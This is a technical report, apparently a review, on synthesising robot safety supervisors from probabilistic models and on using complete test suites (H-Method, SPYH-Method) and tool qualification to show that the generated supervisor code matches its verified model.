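# Mario Gleirscher, Jan Peleska and Wen-ling Huang on complete testing of synthesised safety supervisors

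## Safety supervisors and the gap between a verified model and running code

A safety supervisor is a small controller that monitors a machine and its surroundings and intervenes when a hazard arises. It responds to discrete events, such as a person reaching through a light barrier, by switching the machine to a slower mode or cutting its power, which keeps the machine in a safe state or returns it to one. It does not steer the machine from moment to moment. Applications include automated driving and robots that work beside people without a fence.

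Engineers can write a supervisor by hand or synthesise it, which means having software derive it from a mathematical model of the workplace. With synthesis, they can also use the model to check that the probability of an accident stays below a chosen limit. But the robot runs a program, and a mistake in turning the model into that program can void the guarantee. Mario Gleirscher and Jan Peleska, computer scientists at the University of Bremen, worked out how to test the program so that passing every test proves, under stated conditions, that it is equivalent to its model.

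Gleirscher and Peleska outlined the method as work in progress in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021). Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska turned it into a five-stage workflow in *Sound Development of Safety Supervisors* (2022) and argued that the stages fit together. Both papers use a theory of testing by Wen-ling Huang and Peleska, and Huang co-wrote a 2023 paper with Gleirscher on testing software modules. Gleirscher had developed the synthesis part earlier with Radu Calinescu at the University of York, and the Bremen papers reuse it and its main example.

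### The work cell

The example is a work cell at a British company, which the University of Sheffield rebuilt in its laboratory. An operator and a robot arm exchange parts across a workbench. The arm takes a workpiece from the left-hand tray, carries it to a spot welder, and puts the finished piece on the right. A light barrier detects anyone who reaches across the bench, and a laser range finder measures how close a person is to the welder.

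Several things can go wrong here, and the papers concentrate on three. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, define them in their hazard analysis:

- HRW: the operator and the robot use the workbench at the same time.
- HS: the operator has entered the safeguarded area while the robot or the welder is active.
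- HC: the operator is close to the welding spot while the robot is working and the welder is active.

The abbreviations differ between papers. Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska use HS for an operator near the active welder, while the York study and the 2021 paper use HC.

Each of the three is a risk factor, meaning a critical event that can be inactive, active or mitigated. If the operator walks up to the welder during a weld, the range finder signals "close" and the supervisor moves HC from inactive to active. The supervisor then has to mitigate HC. For example, it might switch off the robot and the welder and light a sign telling the operator to leave, hold both machines idle with the power on, or put the arm into a mode in which the operator guides it by hand. Once the operator has left the safeguarded area, HC counts as mitigated. The supervisor then turns off the sign, relaxes the safety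 mode and lets the welder finish the piece or start a new one, and HC is inactive again. After a plain emergency stop, by contrast, somebody has to reset the cell.

Three factors with three phases each would give 27 combinations. The York group excluded some by assumption, for instance because a lone operator cannot be at the workbench and the welder at once, and their diagram of the cell has 15. Each combination is one state of the supervisor. The supervisor is therefore a finite state machine, which has a finite number of states and whose current state and latest input determine its output and next state.

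### From a world model to a supervisor

Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, described the first version of the synthesis. It starts with a world model, a description of everything that the operator, the robot, the welder, the sensors and the supervisor may do. This model is a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states, and in each state *s* one or more actions are available. Taking action *a* in *s* fixes a probability for each possible next state. In the work cell, a state records where the operator stands, where the arm is, what the range finder shows and which safety mode is on, among other things.

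The model represents human error and faulty equipment as probabilities. The range finder misses an entering operator in 5% of cases, and there is a 10% chance that the operator walks in despite knowing that the machines are active. If the supervisor fails to notice HC or reacts too late, an accident follows with a probability of 20%. The York group acknowledges that these figures are guesses, since it had no accident data for the cell. It argues that the synthesis depends more on how the modes rank by danger than on exact figures. That is plausible for choosing between supervisors, but it gives less support to any absolute accident probability calculated from the model.

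The engineer then leaves the supervisor's reactions open. For HC, the York study's model includes three mitigations and two ways to resume. A policy is a rule that settles such choices by assigning an action to each state. Chance alone then determines what happens next, so the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, and a computer can calculate the probability of an accident.

The policy in the 2020 version also fixed what the operator and the robot would do wherever the model left them a choice, so the guarantee held only if the operator made those choices. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues weakened this assumption by making the choices of people and machines random and leaving only the supervisor's decisions to the search. The supervisor then has a reaction for every state those random choices can lead to. They also made the supervisor take turns with the people and machines,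 so that it can respond after each event it monitors.

Requirements come next, and the engineer writes them in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time and how likely it is. The formula

$$P_{>p}\,[\,\mathsf{G}\;\neg\textit{accident}\,]$$

means that with a probability above *p* there is never an accident; G stands for "always" and ¬ for "not". Another requirement concerns the supervisor's reaction to a hazard *f*:

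$$\mathsf{A}\,\mathsf{G}\,(f_{\text{active}} \rightarrow P_{>p}\,[\,\mathsf{F}\;f_{\text{mitigated}}\,])$$

Here A means "on every possible course of events" and F means "at some point". So whenever *f* is active, the cell must have a probability above *p* of reaching a state in which *f* is mitigated.

The remaining steps use a model checker, a program that explores the reachable states of a model and determines whether a formula holds in it, or with what probability. The York group used Prism, and for the later version added EvoChecker, which searches the possible supervisors by an evolutionary method. The engineer also scores actions for productivity, risk and nuisance to the operator. Among the policies that satisfy the requirements, the tools look for one that no other policy beats on one score without doing worse on another. The supervisor's part of that policy is the controller behaviour,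 a table of reactions that has yet to be turned into a program.

### What the York study found

Most of the results of Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues concern the model. They calculated the chance of returning to safety without an accident from states in which a hazard is already present. On average, this chance was 87% without a supervisor and 97% with one. From the most dangerous state, the chance of avoiding an accident was 63% with or without the supervisor. These figures all assume that a hazard is already present, so they are not accident rates for a working day.

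The group also compared 18 supervisors that react differently to the three hazards. Two of the milder reactions need a word of explanation. Power and force limiting lets the robot carry on but caps the force it can apply. Speed and separation monitoring adapts the robot's speed to its distance from the operator. The choice of reaction to HC made no difference to the scores, which reduces the comparison to six cases and a cell without any supervisor:

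| Reaction to HRW | Reaction to HS | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| power and force limiting | stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| stop | power and force limiting | 46.26 | 49 |
| stop | speed and separation monitoring | 48.15 | 59 |
| power and force limiting | power and force limiting | 49.90 | 58 |
| power and force limiting | speed and separation monitoring | 51.42 | 68 |
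| no supervisor | no supervisor | 64.19 | 291 |

Both scores are in the model's own units. The most productive supervisor scores almost 40% higher on productivity than one that stops the cell at every hazard, and a fifth lower than the cell with no protection. The second row looks like the best trade-off. Relaxing only the reaction to HRW gains much of the productivity with very little risk, whereas also relaxing the reaction to HS raises the risk from 9 to 58 or more.

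Model size was not an obstacle for a cell like this one. In the 2020 style of synthesis, a model with HC as the only critical event had 322 states and took a fraction of a second. A model with seven critical events had more than 21,000 states, and Prism still needed less than a minute for each search.

To get from the model to a program, the group translated a supervisor into C#. Covid restrictions limited access to the laboratory, so they ran it in a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the cell and offers the same connections as the real equipment. In the test scenario, an operator reaches across the workbench and then walks to the welder, with waiting times that vary at random. The group ran the scenario 100 times in under two hours and checked every recording against requirements carried over from the model. The supervisor detected and mitigated the hazards correctly each time.

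In a further scenario, one operator reached across the bench while a second walked to the welder. The supervisor responded to the first operator but gave the second no warning and left the welder on. The code did what the model prescribed, but the model included only one operator. No comparison of code with model, including the Bremen method, can reveal this kind of fault, however thorough it is. The York group notes that a proper risk assessment would normally identify the two-operator case, and that the case was not relevant to this process.

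Stefanakos, Calinescu, Douthwaite and colleagues (2022) later applied the synthesis beyond the one cell. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, they used probabilistic model checking to derive a supervisor for a mobile robot that carries out a machining process alongside an operator.

### Why test code that comes from a verified model?

Gleirscher and Peleska argue from four premises that the program is worth testing even if the model checker has proved the policy safe.

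The guarantee applies to the model, a Markov chain that the model checker examined. The accident probabilities carry over to the factory only if the world model errs on the safe side and the program does exactly what the controller behaviour prescribes. Gleirscher and Peleska qualify their description of the guarantee with the words "when implemented correctly".

The second premise is that producing the program takes several steps, carried out by different tools. Gleirscher's tool YAP produces the world model from a description of the hazards, and Prism or EvoChecker finds the policy. For each transition of the supervisor, YAP then splits the starting state into what the sensors report and which phases the risk factors are in. Together these form a guard, the condition under which the program may take the transition. YAP works out the commands to the robot by comparing the states before and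 after the transition. It outputs C++ code, which is then embedded in platform-specific code and compiled. If the generator wrote "near" in a guard where the model has "far", the supervisor might switch the robot back to normal speed with the operator still in the cell, even though every proof about the model would remain valid.

The third premise is that such errors are hard to rule out at their source. Gleirscher and Peleska call the code generator "hard, if not infeasible, to verify" formally and comprehensively. A year later, Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska made the milder claim that verifying the generator is costly and that the generator may change.

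The last premise is that certification standards for safety-critical systems require tests before a system enters service, regardless of any proofs. The Bremen papers cite the standards for road vehicles (ISO 26262), aircraft software (DO-178C) and robots. The York study used the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for collaborative work. A new edition of ISO 10218, published in 2025, incorporates the collaborative material. It still requires manufacturers and integrators to verify and validate their safety measures, and for safety-related control systems it relies on the general machinery standards ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which require testing of safety-related software. The premise therefore still holds, but a requirement for testing doesn't by itself justify tests that amount to a proof, which the Bremen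 method provides. The case for those also depends on the other three premises.

### Could one verify the generator instead?

The third premise is the weakest. Xavier Leroy and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove that their C compiler, CompCert, preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates. A verified compiler covers only the step from source code to machine code, so it does not help if the source code already departs from the policy. But a similar proof looks manageable for YAP's code generator, which turns each transition into one guarded command. The Bremen group also deliberately keeps the resulting program simple, with a flat list of branches inside a loop. Machine-checked proofs take much less human effort than they did, because by 2026 AI systems can write long ones. Calling such a proof "infeasible" was a strong claim in 2021, and it is hard to defend now for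 a generator of this kind.

The better reply is that a proof about a generator covers only one version of it and one target language. The Bremen papers consider supervisors in C++, in C# and as hardware circuits. Each target would need its own generator and proof, and somebody would have to redo the proof whenever the generator changed. Testing applies to the generated program itself, whichever generator produced it. All the targets can be tested against the same model, and only the thin layer of code that feeds inputs to the program and records its outputs has to change.

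This reply shows that the check should apply to the product rather than the tool, but not that the check has to be a test. One could also prove, separately for each generated program, that it matches the controller behaviour, and such a proof would not depend on the generator's history either. If these proofs take little effort, they are a serious alternative to testing. Testing still has two advantages. Tests run the compiled program, so they can expose a compiler error that a proof about the source code would miss, at least if the test build and the final build use the same compiler. Certification authorities also ask for tests anyway.

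Ordinary tests, however, could not replace a proof. The hundred runs in the digital twin all followed one scenario, so they could have missed a wrong guard that matters only in a rarer combination of hazards. Gleirscher and Peleska therefore also generate a state machine from the same controller behaviour to serve as the test reference. They use it to derive a finite set of tests that no deviating program can pass, as long as certain hypotheses about the code hold.

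## How the tests are derived and what passing them proves

YAP translates the controller behaviour twice, into controller code and into the test reference.

### Two translations of one table

In the code, each transition becomes a guarded command, which Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska write as

$$[\alpha]\;\; i \wedge r : \;(o, r') \leftarrow \mathrm{ctrSignal}(i, r)$$

where *α* is only a label. If the sensors report *i* and the risk factors are in the phases *r*, the program sends the commands *o* and records the new phases *r′*. On each pass of its loop, the program carries out the command whose condition holds, and all it remembers for the next pass is the current state *r*.

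The test reference expresses the same transitions as a symbolic finite state machine (SFSM), which has finitely many states and whose transitions carry guards (conditions on the inputs) instead of single input values. Its states are the combinations of phases, so a guard only has to cover the sensor readings. For instance, one guard in the work cell requires that the robot is at the welding spot, the range finder reports "far", and the other readings have particular values.

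YAP writes out only the transitions in which the supervisor does something. The test generator adds transitions for every case where no guard applies, in which the machine stays in its state and produces no output. With these additions, the tests can also catch a supervisor that acts when it should wait. The tester can also put the code into situations that the world model would never produce, without simulating the cell. If YAP misread the table in the same way for both translations, they would still agree and the comparison would miss the error, which is one reason the tools need their own checks.

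### Grouping the inputs

The classic methods for deriving complete test suites apply to ordinary finite state machines, in which every input is a symbol from a short list. An SFSM can have far more inputs, or infinitely many if a sensor measures speed or distance. Huang and Peleska solved this problem with input equivalence classes, sets of input values that the machine treats alike in every state.

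*Testing Infinite State Systems*, a May 2016 lecture by Huang and Peleska, uses a train's speed monitor as its example. The monitor receives the current speed, the speed limit and a setting that determines whether the emergency brake may release before the train has stopped. The speed and the limit can each take any value from 0 to 350 km/h, but the monitor distinguishes only six cases. With a limit of 60 km/h, for example, every speed above 65.5 and up to 67.5 km/h has the same effect, so one value from that range can represent them all.

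The finite machine takes the classes themselves as its inputs. A test for it is a sequence of classes, and the tester makes a real test of it by picking one value from each. Huang and Peleska proved that this detour loses nothing. Let *S* be the reference, *S′* the system under test, *T* the translation of a system into a finite machine, and *T\** the translation of tests in the opposite direction. If the tests *U* form a complete suite for the finite machine, then

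$$S' \sim S \iff T(S') \sim T(S) \iff T(S')\text{ passes every }U \iff S'\text{ passes every }T^*(U)$$

where ~ stands for observational equivalence, meaning the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. The middle step is what completeness of the finite suite means. The outer steps hold because both systems treat all values in a class alike. So the real tests form a complete suite whenever the finite ones do, and any complete method for finite machines will serve.

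The guarantee holds only if the code also respects the classes. If the code had 66.5 where the model has 65.5, a test at 67 would pass, but a train at 66 would get a warning instead of the brake. Huang and Peleska therefore recommend drawing a new random value each time a class comes up and adding values at the boundaries. This keeps the guarantee for code that respects the classes and makes the tests much better at finding errors in other code. *Model-Based Conformance Testing and Property Testing With Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang, Krafczyk and Peleska, 2022) presents a later theory that also covers outputs the system calculates from its inputs, such as a brake force that rises with speed. A supervisor with a short list of commands does not need this later theory.

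Gleirscher and Peleska find the supervisor's input classes by forming every combination of true and false guards and keeping those that at least one input can satisfy. The 2022 paper simplifies this step. Because the supervisor's guards exclude one another, it treats each guard as its own class. In the work cell, each guard also fixes a value for every reading, so each class contains only one combination of readings and the tester doesn't have to choose one.

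### Seven tests that amount to a proof

A test suite is complete if, under stated hypotheses, every equivalent implementation passes it and every other one fails at least one test. A finite suite can be complete even for a supervisor that runs for years. Peleska and Huang (2021) prove in their lecture notes, *Test Automation*, that if a machine with *n* states and one with *m* states differ, they differ on some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 1 inputs. Testing every sequence of that length is therefore complete, though wasteful.

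A small machine, invented for this report, shows how much work a tester can save. It has one risk factor and three inputs: *d* (person detected), *s* (welder stopped) and *c* (person gone). A dash means no output and no change of state.

| State | *d* | *s* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inactive) | "stop", go to a | – | – |
| a (active) | – | "safe mode", go to m | – |
| m (mitigated) | – | – | "resume", go to 0 |

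The machine has *n* = 3 states. We assume the code also has at most three, so *m* = 3. There are 243 sequences of five inputs, but seven tests are enough with the H-Method, which Rita Dorofeeva, Khaled El-Fakih and Nina Yevtushenko published in 2005. Each test starts in state 0.

| Transition to check | Test | Expected last output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on *s* | *sd* | "stop" |
| 0 on *c* | *cd* | "stop" |
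| a on *d* | *dds* | "safe mode" |
| a on *c* | *dcs* | "safe mode" |
| m on *d* | *dsdc* | "resume" |
| m on *s* | *dssc* | "resume" |
| m on *c* | *dscd* | "stop" |

Every test takes the code to a state, triggers a transition there, and adds one more input to find out which state the transition led to. These steps also trigger the two transitions missing from the table, 0 on *d* and a on *s*.

Code that passes reacts differently at the start, after *d*, and after *ds*. Of these three points, *d* produces "stop" only at the first, *s* produces "safe mode" only at the second, and *c* produces "resume" only at the third. So the code is in a different state at each point, and by assumption it has no other states. The last input of each test therefore identifies the state that the tested transition reached. All nine transitions have the right output and the right target, so the code and the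 reference agree on every sequence of inputs, however long.

Faulty code might go from m to a on *c*, instead of to 0, but still output "resume". Without their last inputs, the seven tests still run every transition at least once, but they miss this fault because every output is correct. The test *dscd* exposes it because after "resume" the code is in the active state, where it doesn't react to *d*. In use, the welder would keep running when the next person walks up. Peleska and Huang's notes describe a two-state machine with the same kind of fault, and running every transition misses it there too.

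### What the proof assumes, and how to check it

The argument fails if the code has a fourth state. Suppose that *c* leads from m to an extra state in which *d* still produces "stop" but the code then stays in that state and ignores *s*. All seven tests still pass. When the second person arrives, the welder stops as it should, but the supervisor never switches to safe mode. Only a longer sequence such as *dscds* reveals this.

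*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) examines hypotheses of this kind. One of them allows code with any number of states, provided that each state can be reached within a given number of transitions from a state reached by one of a chosen set of short input sequences. The paper gives an H-Method suite that is complete for implementations with up to three states but not under this hypothesis, even when the limit is a single transition. Calling a suite complete therefore means little without specifying which implementations it is complete for.

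The supervisor's code must be deterministic, have no more than *m* states, and use the same guards as the test reference. Someone testing a device without seeing its code would have to assume that these three conditions hold. Gleirscher and Peleska can check them, because the verification of safety-critical systems requires access to the source code.

The code is simple enough to check with the standard Unix tools grep, sed and sort, which search, edit and sort lines of text. Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska propose using them to confirm that the guards in the code are exactly those in the reference. Since these guards exclude one another, at most one command applies on any pass of the loop, so the code is deterministic. A similar comparison shows that the code uses the same states as the reference, and they conclude that *m* = *n*.

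To be safe, however, *m* should be the number of states in the finite machine before the test generator minimises it. Minimising merges states that no sequence of inputs can tell apart, and *n* counts only the states that remain. The code still has all the original states, and a fault could make two of them behave differently even though they are merged in the reference. The speed monitor, for example, has five states, but "normal" and "overspeed" react alike to every further input, so the minimised machine has four. Huang and Peleska's suite for it assumes four states and has 42 tests. A suite built the same way but allowing for a fifth state would have 252.

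Once the checks have succeeded, the faults left for the tests to find are a wrong command to the robot, a wrong next state, a guard in the branch for the wrong state, or a missing branch. These faults are also visible in the source code, so a program that can compare guards and states could just as easily compare outputs and next states. Code this regular could therefore be proved correct without tests, and the tests would mainly catch compiler errors.

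### Running the suite

The Bremen group generates and runs the tests with libfsmtest, an open-source C++ library that contains the H-Method and a generic test harness. The harness is a program that feeds tests to the code and compares the responses with those of the finite machine. YAP generates a wrapper that connects the harness to the code. For each step of a test, the wrapper sets the readings that belong to an input class, calls the code for one pass of its loop, and translates the resulting commands back into an output of the finite machine. Together, the code and wrapper behave like a finite state machine, which the harness can test directly. Every test has to begin in the initial state, so the harness must be able to reset the code reliably.

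If the code passes every test and the hypotheses hold, it is observationally equivalent to the test reference, which has one transition for each transition of the controller behaviour. The code can therefore replace the controller behaviour in the Markov chain without changing any reaction, so the probabilities that the model checker calculated still apply when the chain contains the code.

### Choice of method and size of the suites

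The H-Method is one of several ways to construct a complete suite. They differ mainly in how they identify the state that a transition has reached. The W-Method, which dates from the 1970s, appends the same set of distinguishing sequences after every transition. In the example, the inputs *d* and *s* distinguish the three states, and adding both after every transition produces fourteen tests with 44 inputs in total. The H-Method chooses a suitable sequence for each pair of states it must separate and reuses sequences already in other tests. It produces seven tests with 22 inputs in total.

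The SPYH-Method, which Soucha and Bogdanov introduced in *SPYH-method* (2018), reduces the suite further by also varying the route to a state. Once the suite has established that two input sequences lead to the same state, further checks can follow either one. In the example, *s* leaves the supervisor in state 0, so a run that begins with *s* can go on to check a transition from state a. The single test *sdds* can then replace *sd* and *dds*, and six tests are enough.

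Gleirscher and Peleska chose the H-Method because it produces far fewer tests than the W-Method and its rules for selecting them are easy to understand, which makes it easier to show a certification authority that the test generator works correctly. They recommend the SPYH-Method if the only aim is to have as few tests as possible. Accepting more tests in exchange for rules that are easy to understand seems sensible for a small software module, since an extra test takes almost no effort.

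The 2021 and 2022 papers don't report how many tests the work cell needs, how long they take to run, or what share of deliberately altered programs they detect (the mutation score). The 2021 paper still concludes from its proof of concept that complete suites are feasible and "practically attractive". The nearest published figures are in Huang and Peleska's 2016 lecture, where the W-Method produces 20 tests for a brake controller with three states and four inputs, and 42 for the speed monitor.

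A rough upper limit is possible, though. According to Peleska and Huang, the W-Method needs at most

$$n(n-1)(1+k)$$

tests for a machine with *n* states and *k* inputs if the code has no extra states. Take 15 states, as in the York group's diagram, and suppose there are 100 input classes. That makes at most 21,210 tests with no more than 29 inputs each, or about 615,000 calls to a small function. An ordinary computer should get through them in seconds, and the H-Method would normally need fewer. If the code might have just one extra state, the limit rises to 2.1 million tests, so the check on the number of states reduces the work about a hundredfold. The calculation looks different for tests on real equipment, where each input may mean waiting for a robot arm to move. There the shorter suites of the SPYH-Method could be worth the extra effort of justifying them.

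## Why the tools must be checked too

Of the seven tests for the three-state example, only *dscd* exposes the supervisor that returns to the active state instead of the inactive one. If a bug in the test generator dropped that test, or the harness recorded a pass without comparing outputs, the faulty supervisor would go into service with an apparent proof of correctness. Standards for safety-critical systems therefore require evidence that the tools do not hide errors in the code. Engineers call this "verification of the verification results".

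### Possible errors in the test environment

In 2021, Gleirscher and Peleska considered four possible errors: a wrong test reference, a mistake in the testing theory, a bug in the test generator and a faulty harness.

Gleirscher, Peleska and Huang propose checking the test reference against the world model. Since the test suite is complete, its expected outputs determine the reference, so the reference is correct if the supervisor in the world model also gives those outputs. They describe this check in two sentences and don't discuss an obvious difficulty. The world model can't confirm the expected outputs of tests that use situations it never produces, and the remaining tests may be too few to determine the reference.

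A mistake in the testing theory could make every suite incomplete. Proof assistants, programs that check each step of a mathematical proof, help guard against this. In 2021, Gleirscher and Peleska could cite machine-checked proofs for methods about as complex as the H-Method, but not for the H-Method itself. Robert Sachtleben's doctoral thesis at Bremen, *An approach for the verification and synthesis of complete test generation algorithms* (2022), then used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify complete test methods. The published formalisation, *FSM Tests*, covers the H-Method, the W-Method and the SPYH-Method. According to Sachtleben, this verification matters in practice because ambiguities and unstated assumptions in prose descriptions of a method easily lead to programs that generate incomplete suites.

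Isabelle can also produce a test generator directly from the verified definitions, which would rule out most bugs in the generator. For some inputs, Sachtleben's generated programs performed about as well as a hand-written C++ library. The alternative is to check each suite with a separate program. In the three-state example, *dsc* should lead to the inactive state and *d* to the active state. The checker looks for a continuation that the suite tries after both sequences and that should produce different outputs in the two states. It finds *d*, which follows *dsc* in the test *dscd* and follows *d* in the test *dds*. Without *dscd*, the check would fail. The H-Method requires such a continuation for 17 pairs of sequences in this example. The checker only has to look the continuations up, whereas the generator has to choose them so that the suite stays small. Because the two programs work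 differently, Gleirscher and Peleska consider it highly unlikely that an error in the checker would hide an error in the generator.

Gleirscher, Peleska and Huang check the harness with mutation testing. A tool based on the clang compiler makes many altered copies of the code, called mutants, and the harness runs the suite on each. If a mutant passes but doesn't behave exactly like the original, something is wrong with the suite or the harness. This method is good at exposing a harness that reports too many passes, but weaker at exposing one that skips a single test, because other tests may catch the same mutants.

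### One argument in five stages

Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska reworked this list into a single argument in 2022. They borrowed Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about programs, in which

$$\{\textit{pre}\}\;P\;\{\textit{post}\}$$

means that if the precondition holds before step *P*, the postcondition holds after it. They applied it to the stages of their workflow instead of the lines of a program:

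| Stage | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Synthesis | The requirements are complete and the world model is trustworthy. | The controller behaviour can be trusted. |
| 2. Reference generation | The controller behaviour is trustworthy and deterministic, handles all risk factors and has a matching initial state. | The test reference is deterministic, has a matching initial state and lacks only the transitions in which nothing happens. The test generator accepts it. |
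| 3. Code generation | Stage 1 has succeeded, and the supervisor's inputs and outputs are defined. | The code fits the harness and is simple enough to analyse. |
| 4. Test generation | The testing theory is correct, its hypotheses hold, and the suite checker is correct. | The suite is complete, or the checker reports an error. |
| 5. Test execution | Stage 4 has succeeded, and the wrapper and harness are correct. | The code passes if and only if it is equivalent to the test reference. |

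Stage 3 doesn't promise correct code. The argument lets the code generator make mistakes and relies on stages 4 and 5 to find them.

For each stage, the group works out the weakest precondition, the least that must hold for the stage to deliver its postcondition, and argues that the earlier stages provide it. Stage 2 requires the supervisor's reactions to depend only on the readings it monitors and the phases of the risk factors, and this condition has to come from somewhere other than the earlier stages. If the policy also depended on something no sensor measures, such as the operator's intentions, no program could carry it out.

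The stages together establish a chain of models. Let *E* be the people and machines with their choices left open, *E*ᵣ the same with random choices, *D* all the candidate supervisors, *B* the chosen controller behaviour, *R* the test reference and *K* the code. Then

$$(E;D)^* \sqsubseteq (E;B)^* \sqsubseteq (E_r;B)^* = (E_r;R)^* = (E_r;K)^*$$

The semicolon and star mean that the surroundings and the supervisor alternate repeatedly. ⊑ means that the model on the right fixes choices that the model on the left leaves open, and = means observational equivalence. The model checker proves the requirements for the third model, in which the controller behaviour runs in random surroundings. Because of the two equivalences, the requirements also hold for the code.

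Stage 5 is a good example of the detail behind one of these steps. Its postcondition follows from six conditions:

- The suite is complete.
- The wrapper translates each input class into readings that satisfy its guard.
- The wrapper translates the code's commands back into the right outputs.
- The harness runs every test.
- The harness doesn't drop, add or change any input within a test.
- The harness records a pass exactly when the outputs match those of the finite machine.

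Stage 4 provides the complete suite. Thorough tests of the wrapper and the harness provide evidence that the translations and the pass verdicts are correct. The harness keeps a log, and a separate program compares it with the suite to show that every test ran unaltered. This comparison would reveal a single skipped test, which mutation testing might miss. The logging function and the program that reads the log also need to be tested.

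With all six conditions in place, the harness reports exactly the verdict that the completeness of the suite guarantees.

The group describes its reasoning as semi-formal. No proof assistant has checked the argument, and a precondition such as "the requirements are complete" depends on engineering judgement. The format is useful mainly because it shows where evidence is needed, which also makes gaps easier to find.

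### What aviation standards demand of a tool

Tool qualification is the evidence a safety standard demands before engineers may rely on a tool's output. The Bremen group follows the aircraft standard DO-178C and its companion DO-330, which it considers the most specific and strict on this subject. Standards of this kind offer three options for something a tool has produced, such as a test suite:

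- qualify the tool
- have people review the output systematically, in which case the tool needs no qualification
- have another program check the output, and qualify that program

The group takes the last option for its test suites. The checker is much simpler than the generator, and it depends only on the theory of the H-Method. Programmers can therefore optimise the generator without requalifying anything, and if the checker rejects a suite, they fix the generator and run it again. *Efficient and Trustworthy Tool Qualification for Model-Based Testing Tools*, a 2012 paper that Peleska co-wrote, proposes a similar idea. It replays test executions against the model, so that nobody has to qualify the complex components that generate the tests.

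DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the software is and how a faulty tool could affect it. The consultant Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools* (2015) that a code generator for the most critical software needs TQL-1 unless somebody verifies its output, in which case it needs no qualification. Complete testing could therefore replace TQL-1 qualification for YAP's code generator. Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska assign TQL-4 to test tools and their checkers, because they can overlook errors in the supervisor but cannot introduce any.

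TQL-4 requires a documented development process, a full specification of the tool and verification that the tool meets it. The group adds that, for tools that verify the most critical software, the tests must achieve complete modified condition/decision coverage, which means they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, describes narrower conditions for applying TQL-4 to verification tools. The software must belong to one of the two most critical classes, and the developers must use the tool's results to justify omitting or reducing other work. Otherwise TQL-5 is enough. A complete test suite would be most valuable if it could replace other checks, so it makes sense for the Bremen group to plan for TQL-4.

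### Why a proven tool still needs qualification

Gleirscher, Sachtleben and Peleska (2023), in *Qualification of Proof Assistants, Checkers, and Generators*, looked beyond test tools to proof assistants, checkers such as model checkers, and generators such as compilers. They assessed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in qualifying these tools, to establish under what conditions they are fit, or could become fit, for developing critical control software. They used the results to suggest improvements to tool qualification.

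The 2022 paper explains that proving a tool's algorithm correct is not enough, because integers or memory addresses that are too small for the task can still cause errors on the computer that runs it. A verified test generator would simplify the qualification argument, but its developers would still have to test it on the machine where it runs.

Proof assistants raise the same issue. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) presents a proof checker for Isabelle that is verified in Isabelle. Users of the checker must still trust the front end that reads their files, the code that connects the checker to Isabelle, and the process that turned the verified checker into a program.

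Experience with compilers is more encouraging. According to *QED at Large* (2020), randomly generated test programs exposed many bugs in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM but none in the verified parts of CompCert. Yet *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) notes that even CompCert benefits from systematic testing. Proof seems to remove most errors in the part it covers, but the rest still needs testing.

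### Errors in both translations

YAP generates the controller code, the test reference and the wrapper from the same table, so a bug in a routine all three share could put the same wrong guard into both the code and the reference. For example, if the routine swapped "near" and "far", the comparison of guards would succeed and the code would pass every test.

Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska give two reasons to trust the reference, but neither rules out a bug in YAP's translation. The first is that YAP translates each transition of the controller behaviour into exactly one transition of the reference. This describes what YAP is supposed to do, and a bug could make it do something else. The second is that the reference needs no cross-validation because it comes from a world model that the model checker has validated, but a correct model can still be translated wrongly.

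In 2021, Gleirscher and Peleska proposed comparing the finished reference with the world model. This is a better answer, despite its gaps, because it checks the reference after it has been generated. It could catch the swapped values if the program making the comparison doesn't use the same faulty routine. The 2022 workflow does not include this comparison.

DO-330 gives advice for a similar case, in which a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one. According to Pothon's *Dissimilar tools*, it suggests that separate people develop the two tools or that each tool use a different technical approach. Pothon adds that the tools must not share components such as libraries. This is a consultant's view on a question that divided experts, but YAP's two translations would not count as independent by any of these measures.

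The objection therefore stands, although the gap looks easy to close. Someone outside the YAP project could write a small program that reads the reference and compares it line by line with the policy from the model checker. Engineers could also replace the controller behaviour in the world model with the reference and prove the requirements again. The 2022 paper acknowledges that reference generation needs qualification but doesn't provide the evidence.

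### Who checks the model checker?

The same paper explicitly excludes the qualification of model checkers, as a more complicated problem that is still being researched. An error in Prism could make an unsafe policy look safe, and the later stages would then reproduce that policy in code.

In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017), Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated a solution similar to the suite checker. The model checker outputs a proof of its claim, called a certificate, and engineers qualify only the small program that checks certificates. The work was part of a study for NASA that also included a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2, described in NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*.

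Unlike Kind 2, Prism calculates probabilities, but an upper limit on the probability of an accident is also easy to certify. Suppose the tool outputs a number *x*ₛ ≥ 0 for each state *s* of the Markov chain. The checker confirms that *x*ₛ is at least 1 in every accident state, and that in every other state

$$x_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

where *P*(*s*, *s′*) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s′*. If all the inequalities hold, the probability of ever reaching an accident from *s* is at most *x*ₛ, however the tool arrived at its numbers. For a model with 21,000 states, that means checking 21,000 inequalities. The requirement that the supervisor mitigates hazards needs a lower limit on a probability, which takes a somewhat more elaborate certificate.

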